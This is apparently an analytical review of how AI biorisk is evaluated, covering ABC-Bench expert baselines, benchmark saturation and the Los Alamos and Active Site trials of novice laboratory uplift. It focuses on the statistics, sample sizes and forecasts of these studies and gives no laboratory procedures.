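SecureBio also tested the model on a revised version of the virology test, designed to be harder to pass through shortcuts such as clues in the wording of the options. The model again scored about 61%, which suggests that shortcuts account for little of its lead, though the revision may have changed the difficulty in other ways.

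### When the median expert scores zero

Liu and colleagues tested eight models on ABC-Bench, ten times each, and gave partial credit. All of the models that produced usable scores did better than the average expert:

| Task | Experts | Average expert score | Range of model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Screening Evasion | 13 | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

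The abstract makes the stronger claim that all tested agents outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. But three of the eight models refused every attempt at Screening Evasion, and a fourth refused more than 90%, so the claim for that task depends on the other four. The scores also exclude refused attempts, so Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on Fragment Design despite refusing at least half of the attempts.

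The bigger problem is that many of the experts did badly. Liu and colleagues report each model's percentile among the experts, which is enough to work out the experts' scores on Fragment Design. A perfect score was at the 92nd percentile of 12 people, so one expert must also have had a perfect score. A model with 0.76 was also at the 92nd percentile, while a model with 0.75 was at the 58th, so four experts scored around 0.75. Those five scores add up to about 4.0. The experts averaged 0.33, so all 12 scores also add up to about 4.0, which leaves the other seven at or near zero.

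The median expert therefore scored about zero, so any agent with a partly working answer would have done better. By the same reasoning, the seven lowest-scoring of the 13 experts on Screening Evasion averaged 0.04 or less.

The five successful experts on Fragment Design averaged about 0.80, and four of the eight models scored below that. Leaving out the failures makes the experts look better than they were as a group, since a PhD evidently didn't guarantee success. But some of those failures had more to do with programming than biology. Liu and colleagues corrected simple typing errors in the experts' code and still found mistakes in its logic. They note that a specialist would normally do this kind of design work with dedicated software or by hand, and recommend letting experts use their usual tools in future. The agents seem to have been about as good as the experts who could do the task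 in this form, and far more reliable than the group as a whole.

### What passing the baseline left open

Once a model outperforms experts, the original argument no longer shows that it is safe. That doesn't mean the model is dangerous. The argument's premise was that a model needs expert knowledge to be a serious threat, but that knowledge may not be enough.

The preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored every expert on two of the three ABC-Bench tasks. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind nevertheless judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in its own framework, and added safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic similarly gave Claude Opus 4.8 stronger safeguards but concluded that it didn't reach the company's higher threshold, which concerns help for experts and the pursuit of novel biological weapons.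 The companies were judging their own products, so these conclusions don't prove the models harmless, but they show that developers have stopped treating the expert baseline as the line between safe and unsafe.

A troubleshooting question includes a clear description of what went wrong, often written by someone who knows which details matter. In 2026, researchers tested whether novices, who would have to write that description themselves, could get the same answers from a model.

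Some evidence suggests that success on the computer carries over to the laboratory. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write instructions for a laboratory robot, while a human assistant ran them and passed back any error messages. All three experiments produced the intended DNA. The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation, probably because the assistant kept trying until the code ran without errors. But three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 40%, and the robot did work that a novice would have to do by hand.

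A model that passes every test may have been tested on only part of the route to a weapon. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, call for benchmarks based on the structure of the whole task, so that developers can see whether a model could guide someone through each key element. Liu and colleagues also want tests to match the steps of a pathway, and they acknowledge that their three tasks don't cover all of them. Small chances of failure add up over a long project. If someone using a model had an independent 90% chance of completing each of ten steps, they would complete all ten only 35% of the time. Repeating failed steps would improve those odds considerably, but benchmark scores don't measure how often an attacker could try again.

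### Better reporting and harder tests

Readers often can't tell how a company arrived at its expert baseline. To address this, the STREAM standard of McCaslin and colleagues recommends that developers report how many people took part, how they were recruited, their qualifications, the resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and give another reference point. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

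Better reporting can't rescue a test that has become too easy. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher describes many biology tests as "pretty much saturated", meaning that models score so high that there is little left to measure. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report, studied the problem with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

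P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b the question's difficulty. On an easy question with b = 0, a model with an ability of 3 succeeds 95% of the time and one with an ability of 4 succeeds 98% of the time, so the question barely separates them. On a question with b = 3, the same two models succeed 50% and 73% of the time.

Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, but some difficult ones still distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in those difficult tasks, which researchers believe are more relevant to real risks. These gains are a stronger reason for concern than another record on an old test, but the link to real risk is still a hypothesis that item response theory can't confirm.

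Some newer tests don't depend on expert opinion for their answers. The answers in BioMysteryBench are facts that Anthropic could verify independently, such as which organ a sample came from, rather than one scientist's interpretation of the data. The test can therefore include questions that no expert can answer, but this makes the scores harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't know whether the 23 questions its experts couldn't answer are extremely difficult or impossible. When Mythos Preview solved one, it typically succeeded in only one or two of five attempts, which suggests luck more than a dependable method.

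OpenAI has used a test called Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The answers come from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model can't have memorised them. But the test is small. If each result were a yes-or-no question, a model guessing at random would get at least 14 of 21 right about 9% of the time.

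Other new tests are closer to ordinary research. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) presents a benchmark for the judgements scientists make when analysing data in computational biology, such as whether a pattern is real or noise. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, which has 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because charts and images chosen for scientific papers tend to be cleaner than those seen in a laboratory, where experiments fail and observations conflict.

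## 2024 to 2025: the first small trials in a laboratory

The written trials of early 2024 did not test laboratory work, where untrained people may lack skill more than knowledge. Much of this work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by doing or watching. For example, an experienced biologist may see at a glance that cells are unhealthy but struggle to explain how they know.

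By 2025, models were outperforming experts on written tests, but there was almost no public evidence from laboratory trials. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned whether companies' tests captured a model's potential to help amateurs develop biological weapons. A researcher writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, recalls that it was still unclear whether novices could use AI for laboratory tasks "they could not otherwise perform".

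A laboratory trial can help to show whether people can learn the skill a task takes from a model. If they can, the AI arm will do better, and if they can't, both arms will fail. Both arms may also succeed, which would suggest that the task takes less skill than biologists think.

### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

The first of these trials was a pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024 and described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone in both groups did "surprisingly well". The company concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence about uplift in either direction, but that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had suggested.

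The first conclusion is right, because a model can barely improve the results when nearly everyone succeeds without help. The second needs more caution, because tacit knowledge probably matters least in basic procedures, and eight people is a very small sample. If four of them worked without Claude, all four would succeed about 5% of the time even if the true success rate were only 47%. Anthropic acknowledged both limits and later co-sponsored the 153-person trial of 2025.

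The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also studied novices in the laboratory, but has published almost nothing about it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues (2025), states in two sentences that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. AISI doesn't give the number of participants, the tasks or the success rate of any control group, so these sentences are not evidence of uplift. AISI hoped to release more of this work, but had not reported the studies on its blog by late October 2026.

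The link between LLM use and success is also hard to interpret. More capable or motivated people may both ask more questions and do better work, and someone whose experiment is going well has more steps to ask about. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the paper on the 153-person trial, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found no clear link between heavier use and success on the one task where they looked for it.

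For written work, AISI reports that non-experts who used a model to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people using the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the ratio of success rates is smaller. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible procedure, for example, 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the success rate. That is still a large effect, but it is for writing a procedure, not carrying it out.

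### Ten employees at Los Alamos

The most detailed account of an early pilot comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Ethan Romero-Severson and three colleagues published it in December 2025 as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology and randomly assigned five to use the internet and ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1 model. The other five could use the internet but no AI tools. The team encouraged the first group to use "deep research", a mode in which ChatGPT searches the web at length before answering.

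The task was a common exercise with harmless bacteria. Participants had to insert a gene for proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin, and get the bacteria to produce it. The work took three days, and participants had to complete each day's stage before starting the next. The researchers supplied all the materials, and a technician had already checked that the task worked with them. Participants worked separately while observers watched, and they could make a second attempt if the first failed.

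The researchers scored each day as a pass or a fail, mainly by whether the bacteria had grown overnight. At the end, they tested the samples with mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, and counted the task as a success if they detected the protein.

| Stage | Internet only | o1 and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day two, first attempt | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
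| Passed day three, first attempt | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Protein confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Three people in the AI arm finished on the first attempt, compared with one in the control arm. If o1 made no difference and four of the ten people were going to finish anyway, chance would put at least three of those four in the AI arm 26% of the time. On the team's final test, the AI arm led by three successes to two, and chance alone would give it a lead half of the time.

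Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was too small for a statistically significant result. They describe the data as consistent with uplift, but the data are equally consistent with no uplift.

The help participants received makes the comparison even harder to interpret. When people got stuck, an expert offered help, such as with writing another prompt, so that everyone would get as far as possible. This is a sensible way to find where a task causes trouble, but a lone attacker wouldn't have a biologist to help. The paper doesn't report how often each arm needed help. If the control arm needed more, the help would have hidden some of the model's effect.

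### The red button

The team learned at least as much while preparing the pilot. It first gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could speak, listen and watch through a camera, expecting untrained people to find this easier than reading. Most ended up relying on the text. Some disliked the AI's voice, had trouble pointing the camera at their work, or found that the AI interrupted too often with questions.

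The model's instructions also frequently included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues called this the "red-button problem". It caused considerable confusion because a novice can't easily tell whether the model is wrong or they are looking at the wrong part of the machine. The team switched to o1 with text alone, which seemed to solve the problem but created a smaller one. Participants complained that its answers were too detailed and that reading them slowed the work.

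A benchmark probably wouldn't have shown any of this, because it doesn't test whether a novice can match the model's instructions to the machine on the bench.

The preparations also showed that the task was too easy. Volunteers without AI mostly completed it, although they too had help when they got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues think finding a task that is both hard and realistic enough would take a huge number of trial runs. They suggest choosing a realistic task and making it harder with a time limit, missing materials or mislabelled samples.

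A time limit is reasonable because real attackers may face one too. Mislabelled samples are a bigger risk to the study because the trial would partly measure how well people solve a puzzle the researchers invented.

### What ten people can show

Ten people are enough to reveal common faults in a trial. If an instruction confuses one person in five, there is an 89% chance that it will confuse at least one of ten participants. A pilot can also show how long each stage takes and where people fail. At Los Alamos, six first attempts failed, and five of those ended on day two, so a larger trial could have put more observers on that day.

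A trial of ten people is too small to give a useful estimate of a success rate. One of the five internet-only participants succeeded, a rate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. Three of the five participants in the AI arm succeeded, and the interval for that rate runs from 15% to 95%. Estimating a true rate of 20% to within 10 percentage points would take about 62 people in the internet-only arm alone.

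Comparing two such rates is even harder. With five people per arm, the AI arm needs at least four more successes than the control arm to pass a one-sided 5% test. Even if the true rates were 20% and 60%, as on the first attempts at Los Alamos, a trial of that size would find a significant difference only about 14% of the time.

A pilot can rule out extreme success rates. If three of five people succeed unaided, the true rate is unlikely to be below about 15%, which may be enough to reject the task as too easy. Confirming that a task is difficult is harder, since five failures out of five are still compatible with a true rate of 45%.

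Researchers who use a small pilot to plan a larger trial may misjudge how many people they need. For 90% power to detect a doubling of the success rate, they need about 86 people per arm if 20% of people succeed without AI, but about 470 if only 5% do. One success among five people would be unsurprising at either rate. Hong and colleagues, for example, planned for an unaided success rate of 18.8%, based on pilot simulations, but observed 6.6%. They suggest that future trials may need larger pilots.

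### Description or an estimate

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue instead that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather record what mistakes people make at each stage and how they use the AI, and give observers' notes as much weight as the numbers. In their view, regulators and developers don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision that calls for a single answer.

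A scientist at the University of Virginia supports this approach in *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), arguing that uplift "is not a single number". A model's confident mistake can waste hours of lab work or lead a novice to improvise unsafely, and a success rate alone wouldn't show the cause.

Describing what happened in a trial can also suggest safeguards. After seeing how much trouble the equipment caused, Romero-Severson and colleagues proposed that models might refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory machines. A table of successes and failures would not have given anyone enough information to consider this idea. Such refusals would also inconvenience biology students who use the same machines.

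Observing ten people, however closely, cannot support a decision that depends on ruling out a large effect. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it activated AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections, because it said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Ruling that out requires an estimate with an error range, which shows how large the effect could still be. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, the organisation that ran the 153-person trial, could at least report "some confidence there was not a large effect".

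Variation between people is a reason to randomise participants and recruit more of them rather than to stop measuring. Observers also can't tell whether someone helped by a chatbot would have found the answer with a search engine.

A better argument for description is that models change quickly. By the time the Los Alamos paper appeared, OpenAI had released o3 and GPT-5, so even a precise estimate for o1 would have been out of date. Knowing how a model helps or hinders people might stay useful for longer. But such findings can go out of date just as fast, since the red-button problem seemed to disappear as soon as the team changed models.

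The pilot is also a weak example of the method Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. They want researchers to record the number and type of mistakes at each stage, but they publish no such record for their own ten participants, so readers can see that day two was difficult but not what went wrong.

The team recommends one or more large experiments, perhaps run jointly by several organisations, to find exactly where uplift occurs. Researchers would then build benchmarks that simulate those moments and run them on each new model. This is a promising way to get more use out of an expensive trial. But finding the stages where AI helps means showing that the AI arm did better there than the control arm, which requires the statistical power that the team considers irrelevant.

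## Summer 2025: 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks

In summer 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran a laboratory trial with about 15 times as many people as the Los Alamos pilot. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Their main finding was that novices with AI models did no better than novices with the internet alone. Four of 77 people in the AI arm completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 in the internet-only arm.

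Nine successes are too few to tell whether the models helped a little, helped a good deal or hindered the novices, but they are enough to rule out some of the larger effects that people had expected. The trial is still the best public evidence on novices doing laboratory work, because the team was careful about almost everything except its estimate of how many people would succeed.

### Recruits, rules and tasks

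The team recruited people in the Boston area through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Applicants had to be adults who could attend for the full eight weeks and follow written safety instructions in English. They could have no more than two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience with the trial's main techniques.

The participants were inexperienced, but they weren't a cross-section of the public. Their average age was between 23 and 24, and almost nine in ten had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. On a questionnaire about laboratory experience, they averaged less than 5 out of 30. The 127 people who took a non-verbal reasoning test at the end averaged about 115. The general population averages 100, and about 84% of people score below 115.

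An independent statistician randomly assigned people to the arms, separately for the morning and afternoon sessions. The arms were similar at the start, except that 15 people in the AI arm had a bachelor's or master's degree, compared with seven in the internet-only arm. If that made any difference, it probably favoured the AI arm.

The study scheduled 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, five days a week. Participants attended 37 on average, which is high for a study of this length. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before random assignment, so the training could not explain a difference between the arms.

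Participants in the AI arm could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The team added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out, though Opus 4.1 was available only in the last week. All the models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that companies use to block dangerous questions and answers. Refusals should therefore have mattered less than in RAND's study.

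In the internet-only arm, the team blocked all known AI tools, including AI-written summaries in search engines, on the laptops and phones it supplied. Participants could read forums but not post questions or message anyone for help, and they weren't allowed to study the tasks at home. In a survey at the end, 65 of the 76 said they had never used an AI tool during the study, four admitted to one-time or occasional use, and seven didn't answer. There is little sign that secret chatbot use hid a large effect of AI access, though people may not admit to breaking the rules.

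The trial had five tasks. The first, micropipetting (measuring tiny amounts of liquid accurately), was a warm-up. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, and the last was RNA quantification. Together they stood in for reverse genetics, the production of a virus from its genetic material. The team used a harmless virus that can't reproduce on its own, and it chose unrelated materials for the different tasks so that nobody would practise making anything dangerous. Participants worked alone and had to find their own procedures. Staff gave no technical help, whereas at Los Alamos an expert had stepped in when people got stuck.

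Participants submitted their samples under secret codes to two coordinators who had no role in the scoring. The team intermingled samples from both arms before measuring them. Success was judged by instrument readings and fixed criteria, whereas the trials of early 2024 had relied on graders' opinions of written plans. Participants knew which arm they were in, which is unavoidable in a trial like this.

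The team registered its design before the trial began and named completion of all three core tasks as the primary endpoint. It later changed several thresholds:

- On the second day, it made it easier to move on from micropipetting, because few people were passing.
- Before the first cloning samples came in, it lowered the amount of DNA that participants had to produce.
- After the trial ended, it cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because the small quantities of material it had supplied made the original target unrealistic.

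Changing the definition of success after a trial has ended is normally a serious problem, but the analysts here did not yet know who was in which arm, so they could not have picked a threshold to favour one side. The lower threshold can only have added successes, so the trial might have had fewer than nine under the original rule.

### Results for the whole sequence and for each task

| Outcome | AI arm (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | p (one-sided) |
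|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

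The team had planned to use a standard approximation for the primary endpoint but switched to Fisher's exact test because the approximation is unreliable with so few successes. There were nine successes in total, and the AI arm would have needed eight of them for a statistically significant result.

More people produced the virus in the AI arm (14) than in the internet-only arm (nine), but fewer succeeded at both virus production and cloning (four, compared with five). Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants can change a result like this. If two more of the 14 had succeeded at cloning, the AI arm would have finished ahead, at 7.8%.

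Active Site also describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances of completing each one. That would be true if the tasks were independent, but the product for the internet-only arm is 1.2%, less than a fifth of the observed rate. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, and people who did well at one task probably tended to do well at others.

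Cell culture is the task where a real effect is most likely. Fifty-three people in the AI arm succeeded, compared with 42 in the internet-only arm. The p-value of 0.059 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, but the team tested five tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the models had no effect on any of five independent tasks, at least one p-value would be this low about a quarter of the time.

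The difference in cell culture success was significant among people who had attended at least 90% of the sessions or finished all five tasks early. In this group, 79.7% of the 64 people with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the 64 without it (p = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AI arm's lead was 11 people, the same as among all participants (51 successes against 40, instead of 53 against 42). The percentage gap was wider because the 25 people left out had mostly failed. Leaving people out after random assignment can also make the arms less comparable, because access to AI may have affected whether they kept coming.

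The timing of successes in cell culture also suggests a real effect. If people who never succeeded are counted as taking the full 53 days, the AI arm took about six days less on average (95% confidence interval 1 to 11 days). The median number of attempts was three in the AI arm and four in the internet-only arm. The team had planned to look at timing, but only as an exploratory outcome.

Participants with access to AI had about 1.8 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture as those without it. An extra 12 points or so on the reasoning test went with odds about 1.9 times as high, so the AI effect, if it is real, was nearly as large. An effect on cell culture is surprising because biologists think the work depends heavily on tacit knowledge.

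### Pooling the tasks and counting the steps

Hong and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to the data. Both suggest that the AI helped somewhat, but they are weaker evidence than the primary endpoint.

After seeing the results, the team pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They started with a wide range of possible effects and used the data to estimate which were most plausible, allowing for differences in people's skill and in the tasks' difficulty. They also assumed that the AI's effects on the five tasks were related, so the results for one task helped to estimate the effect on the others.

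Access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by an estimated 1.42. Under the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. That range suggests a probability of about 85% that the AI helped at all, which is some evidence of an effect but well short of proof.

A "typical task" is an average of tasks as different as using a pipette and producing a virus, and two of the five weren't part of the core sequence. The estimate also assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, although the AI arm did worse at cloning. The endpoint for this analysis also wasn't fixed in advance.

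Hong and colleagues call the likely uplift modest, which is fair for a single task, but small gains can compound over a long project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, it would almost triple the chance of completing all three. But the tasks in this trial were far from independent, and the observed ratio for the full sequence was below 1, so we can't use the pooled figure to estimate AI's effect on the whole workflow, which remains unknown.

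For the other model, the team divided each task except micropipetting into steps, from starting work to final success, and recorded the furthest step each person reached. The model estimated a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that people in the AI arm tended to get further. An advantage of this analysis is that it uses information about people who nearly succeeded. In molecular cloning, for example, participants had to make two DNA products. In the AI arm, 22 people got at least one product substantially right, but only 12 got both fully right. In the internet-only arm, the numbers were 18 and 14.

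Active Site emphasises in its summary that the AI arm was ahead at every step but one, the final step of cloning. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a person who reaches the fourth step has also passed the first three, so an early lead can show up again at each later step. Some early steps, such as requesting materials, also measure whether people got started more than whether they had any skill.

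The result of the step analysis also depends on which steps it includes. For virus production, ten people in each arm reached the trial's official intermediate milestone. The step analysis instead used a less demanding criterion, on which the AI arm was ahead. The official milestone was an imperfect measure of progress, since more people in the AI arm met the final criterion than reached the milestone. But another equally reasonable list of steps would have given a less consistent result.

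### Why 153 people were too few

The trial had too few participants because its planners expected far more of them to succeed. They estimated a success rate for each of the three core tasks from pilot simulations, then combined the rates, allowing for some overlap between the people who would succeed at cell culture and at virus production.

| Task | Internet only, planned | Internet only, observed | AI arm, planned | AI arm, observed |
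|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The planners' forecast was furthest off for cloning. They expected most novices to succeed at it even without AI, and they expected the models to help more with cloning than with any other task, but fewer than one in five people in either arm succeeded. Their forecast for cell culture without AI was almost exactly right. Hong and colleagues write that success at cell culture was much higher than anticipated, but their own power calculation did not assume a lower rate.

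With the planned rates, a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, the sample-size formula for success rates gives

n = 8.56 × (0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596) ÷ (0.404 − 0.188)² ≈ 72

people per arm. A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 75, the number in the paper. The team aimed for 160 participants in total to allow for dropouts and enrolled 153, so the trial was large enough for the effect its planners had in mind.

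The same formula gives very different answers for other rates:

| Assumption | Internet only | AI arm | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planners' simulations | 18.8% | 40.4% | 72 to 75 |
| The median outside forecasts | 12% | 27% | about 115 |
| A doubling from the observed rate | 6.6% | 13.2% | about 350 |

The AI roughly doubles the success rate in each row, but the required number of participants rises almost fivefold across the rows. The last row would require about 700 people in total. This trial, with 153 people, cost $1.9 million, according to METR.

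Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards how likely their trial had been to detect an effect, given the success rate they observed without AI. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting it. If the models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. These figures may be too high, because they are close to what the usual approximation gives, and the exact test the team used is stricter when successes are rare.

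The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The trial could therefore easily have missed an effect big enough to worry a biosecurity expert.

The absolute difference is more informative. Its interval runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of AI, which is inconsistent with both the 21.6-point gain the planners had expected and the 15-point gain the median forecasts implied. The trial's firmest finding about uplift is that, under these conditions, the models did not enable another 15 in every 100 novices to complete the core tasks.

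A future team could gain statistical power without recruiting hundreds more people. Hong and colleagues suggest giving participants more time, which would raise the success rate in both arms, but longer trials are harder to staff and attend. Easier tasks would also raise the success rate, but they would be less representative of the real work.

A trial that used a more common outcome, such as success in cell culture, as its primary endpoint would still need about 215 people per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference seen in that task. It would also measure a narrower ability, since nobody can make a virus by cell culture alone.

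### What forecasters had predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 77 people to forecast the results before they came in. They were 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes their forecasts.

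| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were so small that none of the differences between them was statistically significant. However, the ranking stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the repeated samples that Parry and colleagues drew from their data.

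Most forecasters overestimated success in both arms, but their error was more serious for the AI arm. With five successes among 76 people, the true success rate without AI could plausibly be from about 3% to 14%. The median forecast of 12% falls inside that range, so it may not have been far off. With four successes among 77 people, the range for the AI arm is about 2% to 13%. The overall forecast of 27% is far above that range, and the superforecasters' forecast of 16% is also above it.

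The virologists made the least accurate predictions of the success rates because they greatly overestimated how well untrained people would do in a laboratory. But they may have been closest on how much AI multiplies a novice's chances. Their median forecast for the AI arm was only 1.3 times their median for the internet-only arm, while the superforecasters' median for the AI arm was twice their median for the internet-only arm. The ratio of two medians is, however, a crude summary of a group's opinion.

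Forecasters also estimated the risk that in 2028 a human-caused disease outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher. The 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial's results most accurately gave a median of 0.18%.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Parry and colleagues had also shown the forecasters one another's estimates, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

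A small revision seems right, because the outbreaks in question include laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices and chatbots, and a trial of models from mid-2025 is limited evidence about 2028. In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert also started from a risk of 0.3% a year, for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. That estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%, when the experts imagined models with several new abilities, including the ability to match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. The later group lowered its estimate by a third after seeing an actual laboratory result.

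The later group also raised its median risk estimate, to 0.7%, when Parry and colleagues asked it to suppose that a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A trial of the same size would almost certainly detect a difference that large, so repeating it could be a useful way to warn of big changes.

A repeat of the same size would be much less useful for detecting small changes. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI arm to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If 6.6% still succeeded without AI, a trial would need about 700 people per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting the rise to 11%. If the forecasters are right, repeats of the same size would probably keep finding no significant difference, even while the models slowly became more helpful.

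The forecasters may have overcorrected. The middle half of their forecasts for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given how imprecisely this trial had measured the number.

Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, argues in his METR post that it was informative partly because it gave a baseline for what novices can do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. He has a good case, since the virologists' 30% figure is well outside the range that fits the data, and a future team can now plan its sample size using this baseline, which is a better guide than pilot simulations.

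### How far the result reaches

The trial's success rates don't measure how likely a novice is to make a virus at home. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and all the necessary materials. They didn't have to combine the results of separate tasks into one project, and the cloning was simpler than much real cloning work. These conditions probably made success more likely in both arms. They could have either raised or lowered the uplift, because a model might be more or less useful for organising a project than for handling cells.

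The eight-week limit, the modest incentives (hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study) and the ban on asking other people for help probably had the opposite effect. An attacker could ask for help by posting an innocent-sounding question on a forum.

The results for individual tasks are harder to interpret because participants chose which ones to work on. Someone who spent weeks on cell culture had less time for cloning, and the team didn't release RNA quantification until the 23rd session. Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. Among those who did succeed at cell culture, 26% in the AI arm and 21% in the internet-only arm went on to produce the virus. About half of the AI arm's lead came from having more people who qualified to try. The comparison still measures the effect of AI access over eight weeks, but it doesn't isolate how much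 the models helped with virus production itself.

Many participants may not have used the models to their full potential. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image. The 40% figure covers only the OpenAI and Google models. The team couldn't export file records from Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all use, so the true share may be lower.

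The data are too imprecise to show whether better-trained users would have succeeded. On cell culture, people who uploaded more images did no better than people who uploaded fewer. Righetti thinks the trial may understate what models can do in the real world, because people take time to learn how to use them and outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. He also accepts that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one produce estimates that are too low or too high.

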